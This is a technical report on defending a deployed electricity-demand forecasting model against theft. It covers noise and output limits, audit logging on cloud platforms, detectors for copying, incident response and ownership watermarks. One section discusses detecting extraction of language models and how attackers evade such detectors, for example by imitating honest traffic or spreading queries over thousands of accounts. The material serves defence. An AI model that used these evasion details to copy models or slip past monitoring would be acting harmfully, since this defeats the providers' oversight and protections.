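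The owner of a forecasting model can set the noise more simply by deciding how much extra error to accept. If the original's typical error is $E$, independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ raises it to $\sqrt{E^2+\sigma^2}$. To make the electricity forecasts 10% worse, the company would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.18 kWh.

Even with that noise, the answers would still be worth stealing, because the thief would otherwise have to learn from real demand, which varies randomly by up to about 0.40 kWh around its predictable level. Measured by variance, one noisy answer would be as informative as nearly five observations of real demand. To remove this advantage, the company would have to add about 0.40 kWh of noise, which would make its forecasts 41% worse.

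Adding noise only to the forecasts sent to suspected customers spares most honest ones, but a wrongly suspected customer would buy power using forecasts that the company had deliberately made less accurate. Wang and colleagues advise against using the method in safety-critical systems and say that customers need a way to appeal. If a company has only a handful of contract customers, phoning the suspected customer is better than adding noise.

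Other defences give false answers only to unusual inputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* explains that these defences assume honest users send ordinary data while attackers often do not. An electricity customer who copied a forecasting model using real meter readings would not trigger them.

### Giving customers less detail

Quantile forecasts are a natural detail to withhold. With DeepAR on AWS, however, each request can specify which outputs to return and how many simulations to use in computing them. Raising the number of simulations from 100 to 400 halves the random sampling error. The gateway should therefore choose these settings itself and discard any the customer sends.

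Customers who buy reserve power need a high quantile, such as the 90% one, but seldom need nine different quantiles. They lose nothing if the service returns only the one they use. A thief could still copy that quantile, but not the model's full forecast distribution.

Shortening the horizon is less attractive. A customer who buys power a day ahead needs all 24 hours. If the company offered six-hour forecasts that customers refreshed every hour, each meter would generate 24 calls and 144 forecast values a day instead of one call and 24 values. The owner should also check who controls the horizon. The caller sets it in each request to the endpoints for pretrained models in AutoGluon's *Run Pretrained Foundation Models on Amazon SageMaker*, but not in requests to DeepAR.

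**Totals instead of single meters.** Customers who buy power for all their meters together may need only the total. For a linear model and $N$ meters, the total forecast for hour $h$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_h(x_i)=N\,b_h+\sum_{l=1}^{168}w_{h,l}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_{i,l}$$

Each night, the thief now gets one equation per future hour instead of 2,000, so copying the model takes at least 169 nights. The company has to fix the groups of meters in advance. Otherwise, a customer could request totals with and without one meter and subtract them to find that meter's forecast.

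A company could go further and return a decision, such as how to divide power between sites, without revealing the forecast behind it. Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026) show in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* that this may not hide a linear model. The decisions do not determine the model if each choice has only its own upper and lower limit, but adding a shared limit on the total can make the model recoverable, apart from its overall scale. Their defence randomly changes decisions only where a small change in the forecast would alter the best choice, which limits how much honest users lose.

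### Computing inputs on the server and delivering in batches

The company can stop callers from choosing the model's inputs by storing the meter readings itself. A request then contains only a meter number, and the server assembles the input window from the stored readings. A thief can no longer send zeros, spikes or near-duplicates, so attacks that depend on chosen inputs stop working.

The server can also add inputs that the customer never sees, such as a paid weather feed. Their effect resembles noise to a thief who cannot look up the data, but they improve the forecasts for honest customers.

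If customers need forecasts only once a night, they don't need an endpoint. The company can run a scheduled batch job for all registered meters and put each customer's results in a separate folder. This limits each meter to one forecast per night without a counter. Someone who stole a customer's credentials could read existing forecasts but not request new ones. With DeepAR on AWS, whoever creates the batch job chooses the outputs, so the company can limit them to the mean.

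With batches, customers cannot update a forecast during the day or test their own scenarios, and the company has to receive and protect their readings. Customers who upload the readings themselves can still submit false ones, so the range checks remain necessary. Readings that come straight from the meters avoid this problem.

Delivering forecasts on a schedule does not stop customers from copying a model with real data, because each customer still knows the readings behind its forecasts. Compared with an open endpoint, it would probably delay the copying of a linear model by a few nights. It would give much more protection to a neural forecaster that is hard to imitate from ordinary input windows.

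### Choosing by customer need

| Customer's need | What to offer | What the customer gives up | What a thief can still collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total demand, to buy power | Scheduled totals for fixed groups of meters | Forecasts for single meters | One total per group each night |
| A nightly forecast for each meter | Scheduled batch with the mean only | Updates during the day and scenarios | 2,000 forecasts a night from real readings |
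| Planning reserves | Scheduled batch with one agreed quantile | Other quantiles | The same, plus that quantile |
| Hourly updates | An endpoint that takes a meter number and uses stored readings, with a budget per meter | Scenarios | Up to 48,000 forecasts a day from heavily overlapping windows |
| Testing scenarios | An open endpoint with range checks and a small separate budget | Large scenario runs | Answers to chosen inputs, enough to copy a linear model after 169 |

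Only customers who test scenarios need to choose their own inputs. If one of the five needs to do this, the company should give that customer a separate endpoint and leave the other four on scheduled delivery. The scenario endpoint could use a model trained only on data from that customer's meters.

Before relying on any of these limits, the company should repeat the extraction audit with them switched on. The simulated attacker should know how the limits work and be free to repeat queries, make larger changes to the inputs, and use several accounts together.

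## Logging calls and detecting copying

Any limit that honest customers can accept still lets a patient thief collect some forecasts to learn from, so the owner also needs records of who used the model and how. Cloud providers log configuration changes by default. The owner usually has to turn on other logging, and some of the resulting records are as sensitive as the model itself.

### Which record answers which question

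On AWS, most of these records come from CloudTrail, a service that logs operations in an account. AWS distinguishes management events, which are configuration operations, from data events, which are individual uses of a resource, such as a file download or a call to an endpoint.

| Question | Record on AWS | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| Who created, changed or deleted a model or endpoint? | Management events for SageMaker | Yes |
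| Who downloaded the artifact? | Data events for S3 | No |
| Who used the encryption key? | Management events for KMS | Yes |
| Who called the endpoint, and when? | Data events for SageMaker | No |
| What did the caller send and receive? | Data capture, or the company's own gateway log | No |

Management events include details of the request. AWS's sample entry for `CreateModel` shows the container image and the role, so a reviewer could spot an unapproved container or a hosting role with excessive permissions. Starting a batch job, which the endpoint's own logs don't record, also produces a management event.

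CloudTrail keeps management events for 90 days at no charge. That is too short to investigate a slow copy, because a thief who stays within a nightly query budget may need 227 nights. The owner can keep entries longer by creating a trail, which delivers them to an S3 bucket. This bucket should be in a separate AWS account, so a thief who takes over the production account cannot delete the evidence.

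KMS entries can suggest a download even if the owner has not turned on data events for S3, because S3 calls KMS to decrypt the artifact's data key for each reader. They don't fully replace data events, because one KMS entry may cover several downloads if S3 is set to reuse a key for many files.

### Logging endpoint calls on SageMaker

The owner uses selectors to choose which events a trail delivers. These selectors cover configuration changes, calls to every endpoint, and reads and writes in the artifact bucket:

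```json
[
  {"Name": "Configuration changes", "FieldSelectors": [
    {"Field": "eventCategory", "Equals": ["Management"]}]},
  {"Name": "Endpoint calls", "FieldSelectors": [
    {"Field": "eventCategory", "Equals": ["Data"]},
    {"Field": "resources.type", "Equals": ["AWS::SageMaker::Endpoint"]}]},
  {"Name": "Artifact access", "FieldSelectors": [
    {"Field": "eventCategory", "Equals": ["Data"]},
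    {"Field": "resources.type", "Equals": ["AWS::S3::Object"]},
    {"Field": "resources.ARN", "StartsWith": ["arn:aws:s3:::example-forecasts/"]}]}
]
```

Applying selectors to a trail replaces the ones it already has. AWS's example lists only data events, so an owner who applied it to the company's only trail would stop that trail from delivering records of configuration changes. The first block above prevents this. AWS's example also names a single endpoint, so it would leave out any endpoint created later.

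Data events cost extra, but the amount is trivial for a forecasting service. At the AWS price of \$0.10 per 100,000 data events, the electricity company's calls would cost

$$\frac{3{,}650{,}000}{100{,}000}\times \$0.10=\$3.65\ \text{a year}$$

plus a small charge for storage. For about \$1.10 more, CloudTrail also produces five-minute summaries of activity. As AWS describes them on its operations blog, the summaries can show who used each resource and how often, which saves the company from searching millions of entries.

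Each CloudTrail data event records the caller, the time and the source address, but for ordinary and asynchronous endpoint calls it omits the request parameters. The event therefore does not show how many meters a request covered or, presumably, which customer's model the caller requested on a multi-model endpoint. If all calls pass through a shared gateway, CloudTrail records only the gateway's role as the caller. The gateway can include the customer's identifier in the name of each temporary session, which appears in the event, but it has to log the meters and the number of forecasts itself.

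SageMaker's performance metrics are labeled by endpoint, inference component and server, but not by caller, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI detailed observability for inference endpoints*. They can therefore reveal one customer's unusual use only if that customer has its own endpoint.

### Checking the log with a test call

AWS's documentation is contradictory about whether CloudTrail records endpoint calls at all. A note in AWS's *Logging and Monitoring*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, reads "CloudTrail does not monitor calls to runtime_InvokeEndpoint", and AWS has the same note on its site for China. The note is probably out of date. When AWS (2018) first connected SageMaker to CloudTrail, it excluded this call, whereas its current CloudTrail guide lists the call among the available data events. But AWS's services can differ between regions, so the owner should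 settle the question with a test:

1. Call the endpoint from a test role, and write down the time and the source address.
2. Call it again from a role that lacks permission.
3. Wait at least 15 minutes, then open the newest files in the trail's S3 bucket.
4. Search for `InvokeEndpoint`. Check that one entry matches the test role, time, address and endpoint, and that another records the refused call.
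5. Repeat the test for every other way of calling the endpoint, such as through the gateway, with a bearer token, or with a streaming or asynchronous call.

CloudTrail's Event history page doesn't show data events, so an owner won't find the entries for these calls there. Older guides may recommend searching with CloudTrail Lake, but AWS closed it to new customers on May 31, 2026, according to AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change*. If the entries are also missing from the bucket, the gateway's log is the only record of who called.

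The test entry also has a `readOnly` field, which affects CloudTrail Insights. This optional feature raises alerts on unusual activity. Insights can monitor call rates, but for data events it counts only calls that write. AWS's permission list classifies `InvokeEndpoint` as a read. If the test entry also marks it as a read, a sudden jump in forecasts will not trigger a call-rate alert. Insights also monitors error rates for both reads and writes, so it could flag a customer who repeatedly tries endpoints that belong to others.

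### Capturing inputs and forecasts

The owner can record what callers send and receive by turning on SageMaker's data capture in the endpoint configuration and choosing what percentage of calls to save. AWS has closed Model Monitor to new customers, but data capture works without it, and several of the replacements in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* depend on data capture.

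A thief who obtained captured data could use it to train a copy of the model, because each record pairs an input with the model's answer. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports data capture for inference workloads* (2026) suggests that customers of HyperPod, Amazon's service for large computing clusters, use their captured traffic for fine-tuning and for training smaller models.

Amazon's Python toolkit captures 20% of calls by default, according to AWS's *Capture data from real-time endpoint*. For the electricity company, that is 730,000 pairs a year, as many as one customer receives, but drawn from all 10,000 meters. The toolkit saves the pairs in its default bucket unless the owner names another destination, and any role with `AmazonSageMakerFullAccess` can read that bucket.

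The captured data therefore needs the same protection as the model artifact. The company should send it to a separate bucket and can choose an AWS KMS key to encrypt it. The company should also log reads of this bucket in the trail and delete the contents once it no longer needs them. Turning on capture requires a new endpoint configuration, which produces a management event, so the company can set an alert for unapproved capture.

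Data capture is a poor tool for identifying thieves. AWS's sample record contains the input, the output, the time and an event number, but not the caller. Arthur, which sells model-monitoring software, says a caller can attach its own identifier to each request. The gateway should set this identifier and record which customer it belongs to, because a customer could leave it out or reuse someone else's. Capture also stops when the server's disk is too full, so the record may have gaps when traffic is heaviest. AWS recommends keeping disk use below 75%.

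The gateway can often record enough to detect copying without keeping any readings. For each forecast, it can log the customer, the meter, the time and a hash of each day of readings, computed with a secret key. If two hashes match, the customer sent the same day's readings twice. Someone who steals the log without the key cannot learn the readings or the forecasts. The company can reserve full capture for short investigations.

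### Vertex AI and Azure Machine Learning

Google Cloud's Admin Activity logs record configuration changes, and customers cannot disable them, according to *Agent Platform audit logging information*. Prediction calls are recorded in the Data Access logs, which the owner has to enable, so the default logs do not show whether anyone has called the model. With the `DATA_READ` type turned on, the Data Access logs record `predict` and `rawPredict` calls to deployed endpoints, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*.

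These entries do not contain the inputs and forecasts. To record those, the owner turns on request-response logging for each endpoint, according to a tutorial on DEV Community. According to the Go programming reference *package logging*, each entry in Google's prediction log includes the number of instances in the request, so the owner can count forecasts rather than requests.

*Vertex AI*, by the security company Akto, describes how to read prediction logs for custom models from BigQuery. The default account for Vertex AI training code can read BigQuery data in its project, so anyone allowed to start a training job there could obtain the logged forecasts. The model's owner should keep the prediction log in a project where nobody trains models.

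Similarly, Azure's activity log records configuration changes by default, and the owner can turn on traffic logs in an endpoint's diagnostic settings. A separate data collector can save inputs and outputs, normally to the workspace's storage account, which an endpoint's default identity can usually read. The traffic log may not record the caller's identity, even if callers use Entra tokens instead of a shared key, so the owner should make a test call to check. If the identity is missing, the gateway has to record it.

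| | SageMaker AI | Vertex AI | Azure Machine Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration changes | Logged by default | Always logged | Logged by default |
| Endpoint calls | Data events, off by default | Data Access logs, off by default | Traffic logs, off by default |
| Inputs and forecasts | Data capture to S3 | Request-response logging to BigQuery | Data collector, normally to workspace storage |

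### What copying looks like in the logs

Call logs can expose a thief only if the thief's calls differ from an honest customer's. A customer who trains a copy on its ordinary nightly forecasts sends nothing unusual, so no analysis of the calls can detect the copying. Detection is useful against people who need more forecasts than a customer normally requests, or different ones, such as thieves who use stolen credentials or invent inputs.

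Invented inputs should stand out because genuine windows overlap. The electricity model's window is seven days long, so tonight's window for a meter should repeat six of last night's seven days, or 144 of 168 readings. Windows of zeros, or windows invented separately each night, would not show this overlap. The gateway can check for it by comparing the hashes it stored for each day. If a meter's operator corrects one day of readings, only that day's hash changes, and the other five still match.

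This check is an inference from how the service works, and this report cites no published results for it. Before relying on it, the company should measure how well it works by running it on several months of past calls, to see how often windows from honest customers fail, and then on the simulated attacks from its extraction audit. Some honest customers' windows will fail because a meter was replaced or the customer filled gaps with estimates. The check would also miss a thief's windows of zeros if the customer's house is empty and uses no power, since they would match the genuine ones.

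Suppose 2% of honest windows fail the check, or about 40 of a customer's 2,000 each night. A thief who copies a linear model with 169 invented windows in one night would raise the number to about 209, which is hard to miss. If the thief sends only ten a night for 17 nights, the nightly figure rises to about 50. With independent failures, the standard deviation of the nightly count is

$$\sqrt{2{,}000\times0.02\times0.98}\approx 6.3$$

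so an extra ten failures in a night could easily be chance. Over 17 nights, however, the company would expect 680 failures with a standard deviation of about 26, and the extra 170 would stand out clearly. The company should therefore track running totals as well as nightly ones. Real failures tend to come in groups, for example when a communications fault affects a whole district, so the totals will vary more than this calculation suggests.

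A thief can pass the overlap check by inventing a continuous series for each meter and adding 24 false readings a night. After seven nights, every reading in the window is false, but each window still overlaps with the one before. Meanwhile, the customer gets no useful forecasts for those meters. The company can catch this by comparing the readings with the grid operator's records. It does not need the overlap check if its server assembles the windows from stored readings.

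### A detector for language-model traffic

Researchers have tested a more general approach on language models, where an individual query from a thief often looks harmless. In June 2026, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compared whole batches of queries with earlier honest traffic. Their detector converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the difference between two batches with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

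$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here $k$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the bars mark averages. The first two terms are the average similarity between different queries within each batch, and the last uses the average similarity between queries in different batches. If all three averages are 0.50, the result is zero, as it should be for batches of the same kind. If the average between batches falls to 0.45, the result is 0.10.

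To set the alarm threshold, the researchers repeatedly compared two honest batches and took the value that 95% of those comparisons stayed below. They needed no examples of attacks. They scored each new batch by its average difference from 20 honest batches.

The test covered 14 pairings of attack queries and normal queries, in batches of 1,500. The detector flagged every batch that consisted only of attack queries, and 0.3% of batches that consisted only of normal ones. It flagged 93.7% of batches in which a tenth of the queries came from an attacker, but only 59.0% when the share was a twentieth. A competing method flagged 70.5% of the batches with a twentieth, but also flagged 14.2% of the normal batches.

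In a test on five of the pairings, where 5% of the queries in a batch were attacks, the detector caught 74.4% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of batches of 100. An electricity customer that sends 2,000 windows a night would fill a large enough batch, but a customer with 100 meters would have to be judged over several weeks.

Attackers can adapt to the detector, but doing so can make their copy less accurate. When Liu and colleagues simulated a thief who chose queries that resembled honest traffic, detection of the most diluted batches fell from 84% to 70% on one task, and the accuracy of the thief's copy fell from 76.4% to 67.4%.

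The low false-alarm rate may not hold in practice. The honest test batches came from the same collections of text as the honest reference batches, so the experiment did not test anything like a change in season. An electricity customer's July windows differ from its January ones, and a detector that used January as its reference could raise an alarm every night in July. For each customer, the company would need reference data that is recent or from the same season a year earlier.

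Recent reference data creates a different risk, because it may already contain a slow thief's queries. When attack queries made up 1% of the reference data, detection of the most diluted batches fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5%, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest batches. A company that updates its reference data every night could gradually train the detector to treat an attack as normal.

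In many of the pairings, the attack queries also came from a different source than the normal ones, such as Wikipedia text against film reviews, so the detector may partly have recognised the subject matter. Invented windows of meter readings would differ from a forecasting model's normal queries in a similar way. The method could probably detect them if the company compared the readings themselves, rescaled for each meter, instead of the meaning of text. It could not detect a thief who sends genuine windows, because those would not differ from normal queries.

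A detector built for one kind of model can fail on another. PRADA, from 2019, was designed to detect the theft of image classifiers by looking for unnatural distances between one user's queries. In its original form, it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers in the language-model traffic, which is no better than chance. A detector built for text may also fail on forecasts, so it is worth testing one on the company's own calls first.

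### Copying spread over many accounts

A detector that examines one account at a time can miss a thief who uses many. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once to copy the company's Claude language models. The network also mixed its queries with unrelated customer requests. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI reported in a joint cybersecurity advisory that companies had spread similar copying across several providers and platforms to avoid detection at any one point.

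An electricity forecaster that sells only to contract customers with registered meters is much harder to attack in this way, because nobody can easily create 20,000 fake energy suppliers. But two customers may have the same parent company, or a customer may resell its access, and a forecasting service that accepts anyone with a payment card has a problem closer to Anthropic's. The company should therefore also run its checks on groups of accounts that share an owner, a payment method or a network address, and on all traffic together. Pooling accounts can make a thief harder to detect, though, because one thief among 20 equally active honest accounts supplies under a twentieth of the queries, the range in which Liu and colleagues' detector performed worst.

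### How many alerts are false

Copying is presumably rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a detector checks each of $N$ customers once a day and wrongly flags an honest customer on a share $f$ of days. If one customer copies the model for $d$ days in the year and the detector flags a share $t$ of those days, the share of alerts that are true is

$$\frac{t\,d}{t\,d+f\,(365N-d)}$$

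Suppose a detector checks each customer's calls daily, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per customer per day, and flags 90% of the days in a copying campaign. If a company has five customers and one ten-day campaign in a year, it gets 9 true alerts and about 18 false ones, so one alert in three is true. With 1,000 customers and the same campaign, it gets about 3,650 false alerts, and only about one alert in 400 is true.

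If each alert takes half an hour to check, the company with five customers needs about 14 hours a year to check them all. The company with 1,000 customers needs more than 1,800 hours, roughly one person's full-time job. Staff who check hundreds of false alerts in a row are likely to miss the real one.

These figures also apply only if somebody attacks every year. If the five-customer company faces one such campaign in ten years, it will get about 180 false alerts and the same 9 true ones.

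Requiring alerts on two consecutive days removes most false alerts. If false alerts are independent, an honest customer triggers two in a row with probability $0.01^2$, or one in 10,000. The ten-day campaign has nine pairs of consecutive days, and the detector flags both days of a given pair with probability $0.9^2=0.81$.

| Customers | Rule | True alerts a year | False alerts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
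| 5 | Any one day | 9 | 18 |
| 5 | Two days in a row | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | Any one day | 9 | 3,650 |
| 1,000 | Two days in a row | 7.3 | 37 |

In practice, the improvement will be smaller because false alerts are not independent. A heatwave lasts for several days and changes every customer's readings at once. If most customers trigger an alert on the same night, staff should first look for a shared cause, such as the weather or a faulty data feed, and treat the alerts as one event.

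Waiting for a second day gives the thief another day to send queries. This delay hardly matters for a neural forecaster that takes months to copy. But at one query per second, a thief can send the 169 queries that copy a linear model in under three minutes, probably before CloudTrail has delivered the log. For such a model, the logs can provide evidence after the theft, but only checks that the gateway makes before answering can interrupt it.

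### Alert rules

The most useful alerts are for events that should almost never happen, such as an artifact download by anything other than the hosting role or the release process. They produce few false alarms, however many customers the company has.

| Event | What it may mean | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| An unexpected principal reads an artifact or captured data | Theft of the model or of a training set for a copy | At once |
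| Someone stops a trail or changes its selectors | An attempt to hide other activity | At once |
| Someone changes the artifact key's policy | Preparation to decrypt a stolen file | At once |
| Someone deploys an unapproved container or role, or turns on data capture | Access through the hosted model | At once |
| Someone starts a batch job outside the schedule | Bulk collection of forecasts | At once |
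| A customer's credentials appear from a new network | Stolen credentials | Same day |
| A customer is repeatedly refused access to other customers' models | A search for weak permissions | Same day |
| Many windows fail the overlap or range check | Invented inputs | Same day; at once for a linear model |
| A customer's inputs differ from its usual ones for several days | Copying, or a change in the customer's business | Weekly review |

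The rule for artifact reads can miss an intruder in a container, who may use the hosting role itself. The company can narrow this gap by comparing each read with the times when an endpoint started or added a server. Amazon GuardDuty, a threat-detection service, can also flag credentials taken from one of the company's Amazon servers and used to call SageMaker from another AWS account. It is designed to find stolen credentials and suspicious configuration changes, so the company cannot rely on it to detect a customer who is training a substitute model.

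A statistical alert justifies a closer look at the customer's calls, but it isn't enough to accuse the customer of copying the model. Staff can first check whether the customer has added meters, changed its software or repeated calls after an outage. If none of these explains the alert, what the company should do next depends on the evidence and the contract.

The company should test the rules by running the extraction audit's simulated thief against a copy of the service with all the alerts switched on. It should record how many forecasts the thief has collected when the first alert appears, then look up how good a substitute model the thief could build from that many. An alert after 20,000 forecasts is early if a useful substitute takes 500,000 to build, but far too late if it takes only 169.

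## Responding to a suspected theft and proving ownership

An owner who finds a theft has minutes or hours to stop further loss, and perhaps years to show that a rival's model is a copy. Mistakes in the first hours can destroy the evidence needed later.

### The first hours

| | Stolen file | Hijacked hosting identity | Copying through the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | File and key logs | The same, plus container logs | Gateway log |
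| Cut off | The principal that read the file | The role's credentials | The stolen credentials or the suspected customer's free-form calls |
| Contain | Other files that principal can read | Move customers to a clean endpoint with a new role | Switch to scheduled delivery |
| Measure | Which artifacts left | Everything the role could read | How many forecasts left |

Staff should first suspend any rules that delete old logs, then copy the logs to an account the suspect cannot reach. A second person should cut off the suspect's access at the same time, because a thief can copy a linear model in under three minutes.

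Deleting a permanent key does not end every session a thief has started with it. On AWS, temporary credentials for a role keep working until they expire, unless the owner adds a policy statement that denies requests made with credentials issued before a given time. On Azure, a company that replaces a shared endpoint key should warn the other customers who use it.

If the intruder is inside a container, immediately removing the hosting role's permissions could take the forecasts offline the next time SageMaker adds a server. The electricity company can instead start a clean endpoint with a new role and network isolation, move the customer to it, and then remove the old role's permissions. The intruder can use those permissions until then, so if they are broad, the company should remove them immediately and accept a possible outage. Staff should also look for roles and keys that the intruder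 created, and check the signature on every stored artifact.

File logs show which artifacts the thief downloaded. If the company never turned on data events for S3, it should assume that the thief took every file the stolen identity could read. To assess whether the thief could have copied a model by querying it, the company adds up the forecasts in the gateway log and compares the total with the results of its extraction audit. Stolen credentials used for nine hours at one forecast a second yield 32,400 forecasts. That is more than enough to copy a linear model, but far fewer than the 500,000 needed to copy the neural forecaster in the earlier example.

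The contract usually sets the deadline for telling customers about a theft. If the thief could also read household data, privacy law may set a shorter deadline. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives a company 72 hours from learning of a personal-data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The theft of a model file can also count as a personal-data breach, because the thief can run membership inference on the model with unlimited queries.

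### What key rotation and retraining can recover

Rotating an encryption key does not protect a model that a thief has already downloaded. S3 decrypts the artifact before sending it, so the thief can run the model without a key. Rotation only changes how the key service protects new data keys. AWS keeps the old key material so that existing files stay readable, so a thief with permission to decrypt them can still do so until the owner removes that permission.

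Retraining can reduce the value of a stolen copy if conditions have changed since the theft. As households buy heat pumps and solar panels, a forecaster trained on last year's demand becomes less accurate. The company can measure the effect by running its archived models on this month's data. It can then replace the substitute's error with an archived model's error in the audit's formula for $G(q)$ to find what share of the current model's advantage a copy of that age keeps.

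If the baseline has an error of 0.50 kWh and the current model has an error of 0.40 kWh, a six-month-old model with an error of 0.42 kWh keeps 80% of the current model's advantage over the baseline. A year-old model with an error of 0.46 kWh keeps 40%.

Retraining on the same data would leave the thief's copy as useful as before. A thief who has meters can also update the copy with fresh readings. The company should therefore update the archived model with one customer's recent data and repeat the measurement. If the thief can still call the endpoint, the new version is exposed too.

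Switching to a different type of model may also weaken attacks that alter the input readings. The thief would have to design the altered readings on the stolen model and transfer them to the new one, which did less harm in the experiments by Su and colleagues. However, no change to the company's own model can prevent the thief from learning about past households from the stolen file.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

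Theft is easiest to prove when a rival runs the stolen model file unchanged. Separately trained neural networks almost never give forecasts that match to the last digit, so exact agreement on a few hundred unusual input windows would be strong evidence of copying. The forecasts will not match exactly if the rival has trained the stolen model further or built a substitute that imitates it.

A watermark is behaviour that owners plant in a model so that they can recognise copies of it. For example, the company could train its forecaster to predict a peak at 3 a.m. whenever the input window contains a particular artificial pattern. A fingerprint is distinctive behaviour that the model already has. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that an owner cannot add a watermark to a model that has already leaked, so an owner who did not add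 one beforehand can only use a fingerprint.

Extraction often removes a watermark because the thief never queries the inputs that trigger it. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) reports this result on four datasets, for both ordinary neural networks and classifiers that represent inputs as very long vectors. The copies agreed closely with the originals, but the watermark check did no better than chance in every configuration. An electricity customer who trains a copy on real windows of data would never encounter the artificial pattern that triggers the watermark.

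Other experiments had mixed results. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) tested a planted watermark on models that classify the nodes of a network. In typical copies, the watermark check succeeded 70% of the time on one dataset, 100% on another, and 0% on two more. *GraphIP-Bench* concludes that a watermark's survival under one kind of extraction does not predict its survival under others.

Some watermarks are designed to survive copying or removal attacks. *T2S* (2026) reports that copying a stolen model a second time reduced the watermark's success by no more than 0.5%. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a removal attack that cut the success of existing watermarks by at least 88.79%. It also proposes a watermark that adds an extra class made of unrelated samples. This watermark still succeeded at least 70.15% of the time after both extraction and the removal attack.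 A forecasting model has no classes, so its owner cannot use this method directly.

The nearest result for continuous outputs comes from *NWaaS* (2025), which describes a system that recovered the owner's mark from 10 of 12 extracted copies of models that produce images. Because the system leaves the protected model unchanged, it is closer to a fingerprint by the definitions above. *Deep-Learning-based Frequency-Domain Watermarking for Energy System Time Series Data Asset Protection* (2025) presents a method for marking energy data rather than models, so it could help the company recognise leaked meter readings but not a copied forecaster.

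For copies of a forecasting model to inherit a watermark, the watermark would probably have to appear in ordinary forecasts. The gateway could raise or lower each forecast by 0.02 kWh according to a secret rule based on past readings, with a different rule for each customer. This would barely change the typical error of 0.40 kWh, as long as the rises and falls cancel out in regional totals. To test a suspect model, the company would check whether the model's forecasts follow the secret rule more closely than they follow thousands of similar rules it never used. The idea is untested, and a thief who also trains on actual outcomes would weaken the watermark, so the company should first try it on the audit's substitute models.

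### CREDIT and its guarantee

*CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., February 2026) proposes an ownership test with proven limits on its error rates. The test compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for each input. The owner adds random noise to its model's embeddings before deploying the model. To test a suspect model, the owner runs both models on the same $n$ inputs and estimates the mutual information between their embeddings, a measure of how much one set reveals about the other.

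The noise puts a ceiling $\beta$ on the mutual information, and the test declares a copy if the estimate exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\beta=\frac{\Delta^2 n}{2\sigma^2}\qquad \tau=\beta\left[1-\rho\,e^{-Q\beta/(\eta d n)}\right]$$

Here $\Delta$ limits how far the embeddings of two neighbouring inputs can differ, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $d$ is the length of an embedding and $Q$ is the number of queries the thief made. The owner chooses the constants $\rho$ and $\eta$ between 0 and 1. If honest models share almost no information with the original, the chance of a false accusation is at most

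$$\exp\left(-\frac{2n\tau^2}{[2(2k+1)\ln n]^2}\right)$$

where $k$ is a setting of the estimator, which works by counting neighbouring points.

Shen and colleagues report that the test separated copies from honest models perfectly in experiments on four types of image classifier, with an AUC of 100%. AUC is the chance that a test scores a random copy above a random honest model, so guessing gives 50%. Four older watermarks and fingerprints, which the researchers rebuilt from their published descriptions, scored between 41% and 80%. The test also detected copies altered to hide the resemblance, with changes that lowered their accuracy by up to 10%. The noise lowered one classifier's accuracy from 95.7% to 94.7%.

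The proven limits on error rates are much weaker than these results. One copy had a mutual information of 2.29, against 0.04 to 0.05 for an honest model. With the 1,000 test inputs that Shen and colleagues use and $k=3$, a threshold halfway between zero and 2.29 guarantees only that the rates of false accusations and missed copies each stay below about 76%. Raising the threshold to 2.29 would still allow a false-accusation rate of 33%, and the test could then miss the copy.

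CREDIT's mathematics does not require class labels, and one further test used Word2Vec, a language model that outputs lists of continuous numbers. However, the researchers tested no forecasting or other regression model. They also define an honest model as one trained on unrelated data, but competing electricity forecasters rarely fit that definition. A rival's endpoint returns forecasts, not embeddings, so the owner would probably need a court order to run the test as designed.

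### Why agreement between forecasters proves little

Two forecasting models trained independently on similar public series will agree closely, just as the audit's baseline agrees with the original. They also make many of the same errors, since neither can predict the random part of demand. If this random variation is 0.39 kWh and each model adds an independent error of about 0.09 kWh, each model's total error is 0.40 kWh. Their forecasts then typically differ by only 0.13 kWh, and their errors have a correlation of 0.95.

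The same problem occurs with classifiers. Dataset inference is a fingerprinting method that looks for signs that a suspect model learned from the owner's training data. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) shows that the method can wrongly flag models as stolen when they were trained on separate data from the same distribution. Meter readings from neighbouring towns are an example of such data.

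### A test against independent controls

A fairer test asks whether the rival departs from other honest models in the same way as the original. It uses unusual windows, such as public holidays, heatwaves out of season and the days after a power cut, because honest models have seen few examples and are more likely to disagree. The company could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the windows before seeing the rival's answers, and lodge the list and a hash of the original model with a third party.
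2. Train many control models on data that an honest rival could have obtained, using varied designs and public pretrained forecasters.
3. Set aside 20 controls and average their forecasts to get $\bar c(x)$, the forecast that an honest model would be expected to make.
4. Score the rival $r$ against the original $f$, then score each remaining control in the same way:

$$T(r)=\frac{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-\bar c(x_i)\big)\cdot\big(r(x_i)-\bar c(x_i)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lVert f(x_i)-\bar c(x_i)\rVert^2\ \sum_i\lVert r(x_i)-\bar c(x_i)\rVert^2}}$$

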